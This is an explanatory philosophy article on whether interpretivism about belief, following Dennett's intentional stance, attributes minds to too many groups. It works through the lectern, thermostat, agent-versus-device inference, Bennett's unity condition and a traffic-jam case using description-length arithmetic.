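# Does Interpretivism Make Collective Agency Too Cheap?

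## Interpretivism about groups and the objection to it

Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, is the view in philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs and goals if, and only if, treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. Its best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, who argued for it from 1971, and Donald Davidson held a related position. Both wrote mainly about individual minds. Since the early 2000s, other philosophers have applied the view to companies, courts and states, and have concluded that some of these have beliefs and goals of their own. Critics object that, by the same reasoning, a crowd, a traffic jam or a scattered set of software bots would have beliefs and goals too, and that the theory therefore counts too many things as agents.

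### Three ways of predicting

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. An alarm clock and its owner can illustrate all three.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Only this stance can predict what an alarm clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. If the clock's alarm hand points to six, they expect the alarm to sound at six, whether a spring or a battery drives the clock. Once the clock breaks, this method fails and one has to go back to the physics.

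Most people would take the intentional stance towards the owner. They treat her as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want, and predict that she will act to get what she wants in light of her beliefs. They can do this without knowing anything about her neurons. For example, if she has a job interview in the next town and a train at seven, they can predict that she will leave the house by half past six. If she reads that the train is cancelled, they can predict that she will look for a bus.

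Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires. The interpreter assumes that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that the system relied on an out-of-date timetable. The interpreter attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever the system believes is a means to satisfying them. The interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and assumes less rationality where its behaviour doesn't fit. The resulting predictions are often coarse. For example, the interpreter may well be able to predict which side a politician will take, but not the exact words of the politician's speech.

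Dennett uses this method to say what belief is. To be a true believer, on his account, is to be "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". To have a particular belief is to be such a system and to have that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour. Someone could use the method without accepting this account, and hold that belief is something else, perhaps a state of the brain for which behaviour is evidence in the way that a fever is evidence of an infection. For Dennett, no further fact is needed beyond the success of the predictions, so an interpretivist cannot say that the intentional stance predicts a system superbly but that the system has no beliefs. Dennett accepts that people therefore share the status of believer with much simpler things, and he treats the difference between a person and a clam as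 one of degree, though of very great degree.

### From persons to groups

Dennett's definition covers any system, with or without a body, and the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extended this approach to groups. People say that Google intends to build an automated car, or that the National Rifle Association wants to protect the rights of gun owners. Philosophers had mostly read such sentences as metaphors or as indirect reports about the members. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, rejects both readings and argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. Her *Interpreting Organizations* bases this on the principle that something is an intentional agent if and only if it is interpretable. It adds that organizations have a "rational point of view", a standpoint from which they deliberate and which carries authority and responsibility. Tollefsen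 (2015) gives the fullest statement of the view in *Groups as Agents*, which Ritchie's 2016 review quotes as saying that interpreting a group is "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals".

A group agent here is a collective that has goals and representations of its own and acts on them, rather than a collection of members who each do so. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book *Group Agency* is the other standard work, set three conditions for any agent. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises them as having states that represent how things are, states that motivate, and a capacity to process both so as to act on them. Cooperation alone does not meet these conditions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says that when workers strike or villagers together provide a public good, the agents are still the individuals,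 even if they share an intention and jointly bring about an effect. He thinks a corporation or a court is different because the organized whole pursues goals in its own right.

Strohmaier (2020), a critic of interpretivism, illustrates how the view applies to groups with the example of a philosophy department's library team, which sorts the books on the shelves. An observer attributes to the team a desire for well-ordered books and a belief that sorting them achieves this. The observer then takes a book down, leaves it on a table and predicts that the team will put it back in the right place. If such predictions keep coming true, then according to interpretivism, the team has that desire and belief.

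1. Any system whose behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs and goals.
2. The behaviour of some groups is reliably predictable from the intentional stance.
3. So some groups have beliefs and goals.

The argument is valid. Its first premise is interpretivism itself, which, Ritchie remarks, Tollefsen's book openly assumes without arguing for it. The second premise is a claim about the world, which Tollefsen supports with examples such as a car maker's prices and a navy's decisions to open fire. The conclusion is only about "some groups". The library team would be one of them, but the argument doesn't establish which others are.

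Defenders like this route because it avoids the most natural reasons for denying that groups have minds. A company has no brain and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences. Some philosophers think belief requires experiences. L. Jonathan Cohen, for example, held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true. But if belief consists in a certain kind of predictability, neither lack is a reason to deny that the company has beliefs.

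Functionalism, the main rival theory, does not require a brain either. It defines a mental state as an internal state with the right causes and effects, which may consist of neurons, silicon or office procedures. But a functionalist still has to find something inside the group that has the causes and effects of the belief, whereas for Tollefsen, whether an attribution is correct depends on the behaviour of the group as a whole. She also thinks that functionalism would count too few groups as agents. Her focus on behaviour builds on the work of Dennett, who thought it likely that something in the brain corresponds roughly to the beliefs people attribute to one another, but regarded this as a separate hypothesis that could be false without putting the beliefs in doubt.

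List and Pettit are harder to classify. Strohmaier counts their book as interpretivist because it adopts Dennett's intentional stance, but notes that they also describe themselves as functionalists of a kind. Writing alone, List disagrees with interpretivism on the central point. He holds that successful interpretation is good evidence that something is an agent, but that being an agent consists in actually meeting the three conditions. His own case for group agents rests on their role in explanation. Economics and international relations explain the conduct of firms and states by treating them as goal-directed, and if a science cannot do without a property in its explanations, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. If a traffic jam turned out to be interpretable, List could say the evidence was misleading in that case, but an interpretivist could not, because on that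 view there is no further fact about whether the jam is an agent.

### The overattribution objection

None of these authors wants to count every collection of people as an agent. The groups in Tollefsen's book have a structure and a way of making decisions, and they survive changes of membership. List explicitly excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment, because he thinks calling them an agent explains nothing. The objection is that interpretivists who take their view literally are not entitled to exclude such collections. It is a reductio, which assumes interpretivism and derives something unacceptable from it.

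1. Assume that any system whose behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs and goals.
2. Some crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and populations of loosely connected bots are reliably predictable from the intentional stance.
3. So some crowds, traffic jams, ecosystems and populations of loosely connected bots have beliefs and goals.
4. No crowd, traffic jam, ecosystem or population of loosely connected bots has beliefs and goals of its own.
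5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption in line 1 is false.

Examples that support line 2 are easy to find. A crowd leaving a stadium behaves as though it wanted to get out and knew where the gates were, and if a steward shuts one gate, the crowd will head for the next. Seen from above, a motorway jam seems to creep backwards, gaining cars at its tail as it loses them at its head, as though it were trying to keep itself going. A forest grows back after a fire in a fairly predictable order, as though it aimed to return to its former state. If several hundred online sellers each run a pricing bot that undercuts the cheapest offer it finds, prices fall as though the bots had resolved to help the customers. Strohmaier points out that one can roughly predict what humanity will do by attributing to it an intention to warm the planet, although humanity has formed no such intention.

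Line 4 rests on judgements about cases, some firmer than others. Hardly anyone doubts the judgement about the jam. Line 4 is also only about collectives, so it is consistent with the fact that each person in the crowd wants to get out. The case of the bots is more confusing because engineers routinely call such programs "agents". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, points to a tension between that usage and the philosophical concept, which itself takes several forms and varies with context. Calling each pricing bot an agent in the engineers' sense does not settle whether it has beliefs, let alone whether several hundred of them have beliefs as a group.

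Three different complaints tend to travel under the name of this objection, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched.

The most sweeping objection is that the criterion excludes nothing. Whatever a thing does, someone can afterwards choose beliefs and desires for it that make its behavior rational. Dennett raised this worry himself, using the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. If the worry is sound, it undermines interpretivism more than the reductio requires. Calling a corporation an agent would convey no information, since its furniture would be an agent too. To answer the worry, an interpretivist has to show that some things don't meet the criterion.

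A critic can grant that much and still object that the criterion counts the wrong things as agents. It might exclude every lectern but still include every traffic jam. The best-known example of this kind is the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's case of a single human body that has no brain. A computer on Mars controls the body's nerves by radio so well that it behaves like an ordinary person. We can predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone's, yet it seems to be a puppet. The critic is troubled by the source of the behaviour, since the predictions are too good for the interpretation to be idle or made up after the event. The same doubt arises about a set of bots that move together because one person steers them all.

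The remaining objection is that the criterion makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance. People use the intentional stance when they cannot predict behavior from physics. A visitor who knows nothing about traffic may find it helpful to think of the jam as trying to survive, while an engineer who knows how drivers brake and accelerate does not need to. It would be odd if the jam had goals for the visitor and none for the engineer. Dennett takes the hardest version of the problem from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict every human movement from physics alone. It seems that people would not count as believers for these Martians.

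Dennett answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians could calculate each motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone. But they would miss something real if they didn't also see that countless other motions, by him or by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

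The reply leaves open whose success counts. Ritchie asks whether Tollefsen's interpreters are ordinary people, who make mistakes and disagree, and suggests that a determinate answer requires an idealized interpreter. Strohmaier includes one in his statement of the view, who has all the facts about a system's behaviour and can process them. This resolves disagreement between observers, but it also makes the interpreter more like Nozick's Martians, since someone with enough knowledge and computing power may not need to attribute beliefs and goals to predict anything.

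Interpretivists have four replies to the reductio. The first is that an interpretation counts only if it compresses the data, so that describing the behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals takes fewer bits than listing it item by item. The second is that the group as a whole must meet demanding standards of rationality, such as keeping its attitudes consistent and in line with the evidence. The third is that the pattern must survive disturbance, so that the behaviour still reaches the supposed goal when the parts of the group or its surroundings change. The fourth is to give up line 4 and accept that a crowd or a jam may have a small degree of agency, arguing that so small a degree does no harm.

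## The lectern and the thermostat: when does an interpretation predict anything?

All four replies assume that some interpretations predict behaviour while others only redescribe it. The difference is easier to see in things much simpler than a group, and Dennett provided most of the standard examples.

Dennett is generous about where the intentional stance works. He applies it to a clam, which keeps its shell shut once it believes there is danger, until it is convinced that the danger has passed. An electrician protecting his water pump told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so the solution is to make a better path more obvious to it. Dennett admits that some such talk is metaphor and some perhaps fraud. He doesn't try to pick out the real believers, because he thinks the job would either never end or end by decree.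 Still, the method works at least a little on clams and lightning, which is informative only if there are things on which it doesn't work at all.

### What disqualifies the lectern

Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs and desires, even though we can predict its behaviour by attributing them. Suppose we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern always does. But the attribution gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. If it had rolled towards the door, we could have attributed a desire to leave instead.

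Dennett defines a believer only in terms of reliable and voluminous prediction, and the lectern's behavior can be predicted as reliably as anything's. To exclude the lectern, the criterion must be comparative. It must measure how much better the interpretation predicts than its rival, the best description that attributes no beliefs or goals. This difference is the predictive gain. For the lectern, the rival is that heavy furniture stays where it is unless someone pushes it. That predicts just as well, so the gain is zero. For a falling stone the gain is negative, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not.

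Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. On one hypothesis the triangle is a device, which picks each move by a rule from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. On the other it is an agent, which is trying to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it. Both hypotheses allow for slips. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

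P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed moves under the agent hypothesis, averaged over the possible goals and error rates. D is the corresponding average for devices. The table gives −ln G and −ln D, with higher values for worse predictions.

| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls, turning whenever it faced one | 20.1 | 45.6 |
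| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. A simple turning rule predicts the wall-follower's movements far better than a desire to avoid walls does. The observer ends up 92 per cent confident that the random triangle is a device, although neither hypothesis predicts its movements well. An interpretation therefore has to predict well in its own right, in addition to beating its rival.

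The result depends on which hypotheses are compared. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to another. The hypothesis that it was an agent with a single fixed goal received a penalty of 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis's penalty fell to 30.3. The device hypothesis is also limited, because it covers only devices that see one cell ahead. A device that also knew its position could follow a memorized route to a balloon.

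### Who has to be able to use the rival?

If the rival can be as powerful as we like, the gain may disappear in every case. Orseau and colleagues consider an observer who considers every computable device, favouring those with short programs. Some of those programs contain a planner that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The description of an agent as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner. They suggest penalising computing time as well as length, so that programs containing a planner no longer receive only a small penalty.

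Nozick's Martians, who can predict each of us from physics alone, raise the same problem without the mathematics. Dennett replied, using the example of a stockbroker, that they would miss a pattern, and he adds a prediction contest. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone, and an Earthling hears her say that her caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the driver will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

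McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, object that a rolling rock would baffle this Martian just as much. An Earthling looks at a slope, sees nothing that could stop the rock, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian computes every bounce and is amazed that anyone could know the outcome without doing so. The rock has no beliefs, so the Martian's amazement can't be a sign of them. It shows only that the Martian must work forwards from the physical details and can't skip any steps.

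Dennett's point about patterns has a similar weakness. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, others an electronic sensor, and the boilers they control may burn oil or gas. A Martian who followed the molecules in each would miss that any of them would have kept the room at twenty degrees. If missing such a pattern is what makes the Martian wrong about the stockbroker, then thermostats count as believers after all. So do spark plugs, Dennett's own example of something that can take indefinitely many physical forms, though nobody thinks they believe anything.

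A better answer follows from his claim that the patterns in human behaviour are describable from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". A spark plug's pattern is describable from the design stance. So is the thermostat's, since it switches on the boiler when the temperature falls below the setting. That rule, like an intentional description, ignores what the thermostat is made of. An intentional description therefore has to be compared with the best non-intentional description at any level, because improving on a physical description is too easy. By that standard, describing the plain thermostat in intentional terms gains almost nothing. Orseau and colleagues likewise treat it as a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple.

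Both sides must also have the same information. Given only what Mrs Gardner said on the telephone, the Martian can use physics to predict nothing about cars or wine, while someone using the intentional stance can predict a good deal. This is true whoever is observing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that a measure of goal-directedness can't be objective, because it shows only how well a model fits a system. But how well one thing fits another can be an objective fact. A car's fuel consumption depends on the speed at which it is measured, but at a given speed it doesn't depend on the driver's opinion. An interpretivist should say the same about predictive gain, which depends on how much information and computation are available. A claim that something is an agent is incomplete unless it specifies those amounts.

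Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger when they ask which goal a system has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three. Dennett grants that two interpretations may sometimes do equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly ever matters for people, and he uses the thermostat to explain why.

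### What the thermostat's states are about

Dennett says that crediting an ordinary thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold and that the boiler is off, is already too much, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. We can say only that it can "believe" that some A is too F, and that if it "wants" A to be less F it should do K. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Its states concern heat only because somebody wired it to a heat sensor and a boiler.

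Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping round the doors. The state that we called "the room is too cold" can now arise from a sight, a remark or a date, and it can lead the thermostat to order oil as well as switch on the boiler.

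If someone connected this machine to a water tank, its states would not fit its surroundings, because a tank has no shivering occupants and a heating-oil dealer cannot raise its water level. Each added connection is another condition that an interpretation of the machine's states must satisfy, so fewer interpretations fit. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, whose *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) defended the cautious use of mental language for machines. A short coded message may have several unrelated solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely it is that two of them will fit. With enough connections, only one interpretation is available in practice, though others remain possible in principle.

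The same additions weaken the rival description, which for the plain thermostat was a single if-then rule. For the enriched one, the rule would have to list shivers, complaints, dates, fuel prices and draughts, with a response to each combination, while "it is trying to keep these people warm without spending too much" stays as short as it was. Dennett thinks the change from one thermostat to the other is gradual, with no single point at which beliefs begin.

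### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who counted himself an ally of Dennett, thought this was too permissive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposes that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and goals only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition.

Bennett describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and that link accounts for all the facts, so the goal of getting food adds nothing. Another animal might run after one meal, climb to another and swim to a third, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. These situations have in common only that the animal can do something in them to get food, and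 its movements have in common only that they get it. We would miss the pattern if we left out the goal of getting food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that seem, to the animal's senses, like ones in which the movement would really bring food.

The condition excludes the plain thermostat, since one mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett agrees with Dennett that this is a matter of degree, but he points out that a thing can still rank too low to qualify. Whether the clam qualifies depends on how many different signs of danger it responds to and how many different ways it has of responding.

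It is unclear what counts as one mechanism. In a sense, a brain is one mechanism, and so is the neural network that picks moves for AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Orseau and colleagues note that this network merely reacts to positions, yet its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Bennett's examples point to the right reading, which is that an attribution fails when a simple link connects one recognizable kind of input to one kind of movement. The network has no such link.

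He adds two tests that are easy to overlook. One is whether the supposed goal affects what the system does. To have the goal G, even in the thinnest sense, a system must do some things because they lead to G. A vending machine takes coins when they come but never does anything in order to get them, although some philosophers had suggested that it wants them. The thermostat passes this test but fails the unity condition, while the vending machine fails both.

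The other test is whether there is a reason to expect a pattern in past behaviour to continue in new circumstances. Suppose an animal has run, climbed and swum for food, and can now get food only by digging. Its earlier successes might have come from unconnected reflexes that happened to have the same result. Bennett finds two reasons to expect it to dig. Its ancestors may have passed on many different mechanisms because each helped them get food, or the animal may have learned what works. Without evolution, learning or a designer, we could use the goal to summarise what the animal has done, but not to predict what it will do next.

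### A theorem about tailored goals

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how little an interpretation establishes if it isn't required to improve prediction. They describe a system by its policy π, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of sensor readings and actions. An interpretation is an imaginary environment ε, which need not resemble the real one. It responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and registers success or failure on a channel that the system can't see. ε represents the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings and its supposed goal, which is to succeed at least once. S(π, ε) is the probability that it does. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy has a higher S for the same ε.

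Every system has a permissible interpretation, because in an environment where success never comes, all policies score zero and are therefore optimal. The same is true for an agent that values every outcome equally. Requiring that π be the only optimal policy for ε would exclude these cases, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy meets this requirement for some ε if and only if it is deterministic.

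The proof has two halves. First, a policy that acts at random is a mixture of other policies, π = Σ αₖπₖ, and its chance of success is the corresponding average of theirs, S(π, ε) = Σ αₖS(πₖ, ε). An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one of the other policies does as well or better. Second, for any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment that offers some chance of success as long as the system does exactly what it in fact does, and none after its first departure from that behavior. A clock, for example, is then interpreted as believing that it can succeed only by ticking exactly as it does. Success must never become certain along the way, because after that the system could do anything without lowering its chance of success.

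For this reason, McGregor and colleagues doubt that we can tell agents from non-agents, even in principle, by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. The doubt is justified for any test of that kind. It also bears on *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, in which Biehl and Virgo (2022) chose to check whether a system's workings are consistent with a rational agent's beliefs and goals, rather than compare how well the stances predict.

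This result doesn't refute Dennett's comparative criterion. To write down the clock's fatal environment, one must already know every move the clock will make, so the interpretation predicts nothing new. The lectern's interpretation had the same fault, and the proof shows that we can construct one like it for every deterministic system. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is more productive for some systems than for others, and offers no way to rank interpretations. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation. Such limits do change the result. A driver who needs the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, is certain to fail if he always turns off or never does. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him one chance in four. The best policy for a driver without memory is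 therefore random.

Nobody has yet turned this suspicion into a definition. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 invitation to mathematicians, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as future work. Such definitions would let researchers measure whether an AI system has goals or beliefs.

### From thermostats to groups

The alternative to attributing beliefs and goals to a thermostat is a rule about temperatures and switches. But the parts of a group are usually people, and the best description of what each of them does already attributes beliefs and goals. When a steward shuts a stadium gate, we can predict what the crowd will do far better by assuming that it wants to get out and knows where the next gate is than by using physics. We can also do far better than physics by assuming that each person wants to get out and can see the next gate, and this requires no more information.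 The intentional stance's success over physics, which looked like magic to Dennett's Martian, is therefore no evidence that the crowd has a mind of its own.

Bennett's tests also apply to groups. The online sellers' pricing bots fail them, because each bot responds to a lower price by going lower still, and this one rule explains the fall in prices without any joint resolve to help customers. The crowd does better on unity. It responds to a shut gate, a smell of smoke or an announcement in quite different ways, but all of them are ways of getting out. However, the crowd gets this unity from its members, each of whom would do much the same alone.

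One also has to decide what the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and the triangle on its grid is easy to identify. It is much less clear what a crowd's inputs are, or whether someone who stops to buy a scarf is still part of it. The usual measure treats everything around a single agent as its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard show that this becomes a problem with just two mice after the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

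Bennett's question about new circumstances may separate groups better. A crowd that formed this afternoon has no history as a group, so if we expect its members to find a way out that none of them has used before, we do so because of what each of them has learned. A firm that has spent thirty years keeping the procedures that made money and dropping the ones that didn't has a history of its own, and we may be able to base predictions about the firm on that history even after all its original employees have left.

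## The traffic jam: a real pattern without beliefs

A traffic jam is a harder case for interpretivists than a lectern because it does something. It can travel along the road for hours, keeping roughly the same shape as cars join and leave. To deny that it has beliefs, interpretivists need to say in what sense the jam exists and why existing in that sense isn't enough for agency. Their reply that an interpretation must compress the data comes from Dennett's paper on what kind of reality beliefs have.

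### Dennett's dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. He wants a test that groups beliefs with centres of gravity rather than with the lost sock center.

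His main example is a set of six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. One frame has almost no noise, two have 25 per cent, and the last has so much that nobody can see the bars.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett calls this list the bit map, and it works for any frame. The cleanest frame can be sent in a much shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and lists the few dots that break it. A pattern is real, on Dennett's definition, if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The last frame has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars saves nothing, so the bars are not a real pattern in that frame, even though the program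 started from them.

Such a message has two parts, and its length is

L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule. The second is the number needed to recover the exact data from the rule, which here means listing the exceptions. A very simple rule leaves many exceptions. Adding detail to the rule shortens the list, but the extra bits needed to state a very elaborate rule cancel out the saving. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best rule is the one with the smallest total. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, a later article on how people learn about their surroundings, connects this principle with Dennett's criterion.

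One could try to cheat by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett answers that a general system must name every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ such frames, so the names would need to be as long as the bit maps.

Dennett's next example is a chess-playing computer built in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Such a computer might need ten trillion cells. One could predict its future exactly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by working out the best move for White. That prediction might fail, since the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save about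 as much when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them.

### A jam with nothing at the front

A traffic jam can form without an accident, a closed lane or any other cause at the front, though drivers tend to assume there is one. In an experiment published in 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, evenly spaced and all moving at the same speed. According to the press release, *An accident?* (2008), they had asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. The cars flowed freely for some minutes, but small differences in speed grew until a cluster of cars was stopping and starting. The cluster travelled backwards round the track at about 20 km/h, as jams on Japanese motorways do. The jam formed after five minutes according to Sugiyama's *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles* (2014),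 and after roughly ten according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009).

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, used a larger track, 314 metres around, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. They varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 and tracked them with a laser scanner. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer, and jams appeared once there were 28. With 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars again moved backwards at about 20 km/h. The team excluded most of the first day's data from the analysis because the student drivers had been extremely cautious.

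No car goes backwards. The jam does, because cars leave at its front and join at its back. If the stopped cars stand 8 metres apart, measured from bumper to matching bumper, and one pulls away every 1.4 seconds, the front of the jam retreats at 8/1.4 metres per second, or about 20 km/h. (These two figures are illustrative.)

Sugiyama's model of the process mentions no beliefs or goals. Each car adjusts its speed towards a value V that depends only on the gap to the car in front:

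acceleration = a × (V(gap) − present speed)

The constant a measures how quickly drivers adjust. Smooth traffic is unstable whenever a < 2V′(b), where b is the average gap and V′(b) is how steeply V rises at that gap. Drivers then adjust too slowly for how sharply the speed they aim for changes with the gap, so a small disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. With 22 cars on 230 metres of road, the model produces a jam like the one on the track.

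### Counting the bits

The following figures are invented. Suppose a camera films 22 cars on a ring for 60 time steps and records at each step whether each car is stopped or moving. Listing all of these states takes 22 × 60 = 1,320 bits.

A message that describes a moving jam can be much shorter. It takes 5 bits to specify which of the 22 cars is first in the jam at the start, 3 bits to specify how many cars the jam contains, and 4 bits to specify how fast it moves backward, for a total of 12 bits. Suppose this description gets 40 of the 1,320 entries wrong because some drivers stopped early or dawdled. Eleven bits are enough to identify any one entry, so the corrections take 440 bits and the whole message takes 452. The jam is therefore a real pattern in these data.

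If we add that the jam wants to go upstream, the message grows to 457 bits even if the addition takes only 5, and there are still 40 exceptions. We could instead replace "it moves backwards" with the desire, which implies it. But the desire doesn't imply how fast the jam moves, so the message still needs the 4 bits for speed, and at best it is as short as the description without the desire.

The 457-bit message is still far shorter than the bit map, so on a literal reading of Dennett's criterion, the description that includes the desire also describes a real pattern. An interpretivist who counted every such description as true would have to attribute a desire to the jam. Compression answers the overattribution objection only if an intentional description must be shorter than its best rival, which here takes 452 bits, and not just shorter than the bit map.

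Attributing a different desire to the jam, such as a desire to keep itself going, would save bits if the jam found new ways to survive when something threatened it. But in the ring of 21 or 22 cars described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), a single computer-controlled car damped the wave, and the jam had no other way to continue.

Attributing goals to the drivers is more useful. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who each choose an acceleration by weighing two main aims, to travel at about 38 km/h and to avoid hitting the car in front. The drivers look only 1.3 seconds ahead. With settings taken from the original 22-car experiment, the simulation closely reproduces the later Nagoya experiment. None of the simulated drivers has any aim concerning the jam.

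### A driver and a closed road

Attributing a goal to a driver does save bits when she keeps reaching the same place by different routes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a woman drives to work on 60 mornings. On each journey she passes ten junctions, and at each one she can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Listing her choices takes about 16 bits per journey, or about 960 bits for all 60. On 12 of those mornings the council has closed a road on her usual route, a different one each time, and she goes another way.

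We can describe her as having a habit. This description gives her usual route in 16 bits and then lists the 12 detours. Each detour takes 6 bits to identify the morning and 16 to give the turns, so the total is 16 + 12 × 22 = 280 bits. We can also describe her as wanting to reach her office and knowing which roads are open. Picking out the office from a thousand places takes 10 bits. If she took an unnecessarily long route on two of the mornings, correcting for that adds 44 bits, and the total is 54.

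This comparison understates the length of the goal description, because it assumes that the receiver already has a procedure for finding the quickest open route. If stating that procedure took 300 bits, the total would be 354 and the habit description would be shorter. But the procedure has to be stated only once, while every further closure adds 22 bits to the habit description. After a few more closures the goal description is shorter, and the difference keeps growing. The goal description also lets us predict her next detour, whereas we can add that detour to the habit description only after she takes it.

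A routing rule that handles every closure has to include a destination, information about which roads are open, and a way of choosing between routes, even if it leaves out the word "goal". To an interpretivist, a system that such a rule predicts well has at least a simple goal and some simple beliefs. Nothing in the description of the jam plays these roles, so the jam is a real pattern that has no beliefs.

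### Does the answer depend on the code?

The totals above depend on how one encodes the exceptions. The jam's 40 exceptions took 11 bits each, but it takes fewer bits to state how many there are and then which set of 40 it is. That takes log₂(1,321) + log₂ C(1,320, 40), or about 265 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The whole message falls from 452 bits to about 277.

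The choice can even determine whether a pattern counts as real. If a quarter of the dots in one of Dennett's frames break the rule, listing the exceptions at 10 bits each takes 2,250 bits, more than the bit map. An efficient code needs only about 730 bits. Dennett's criterion allows for this because it requires only that a shorter description exist, not that anyone has found it.

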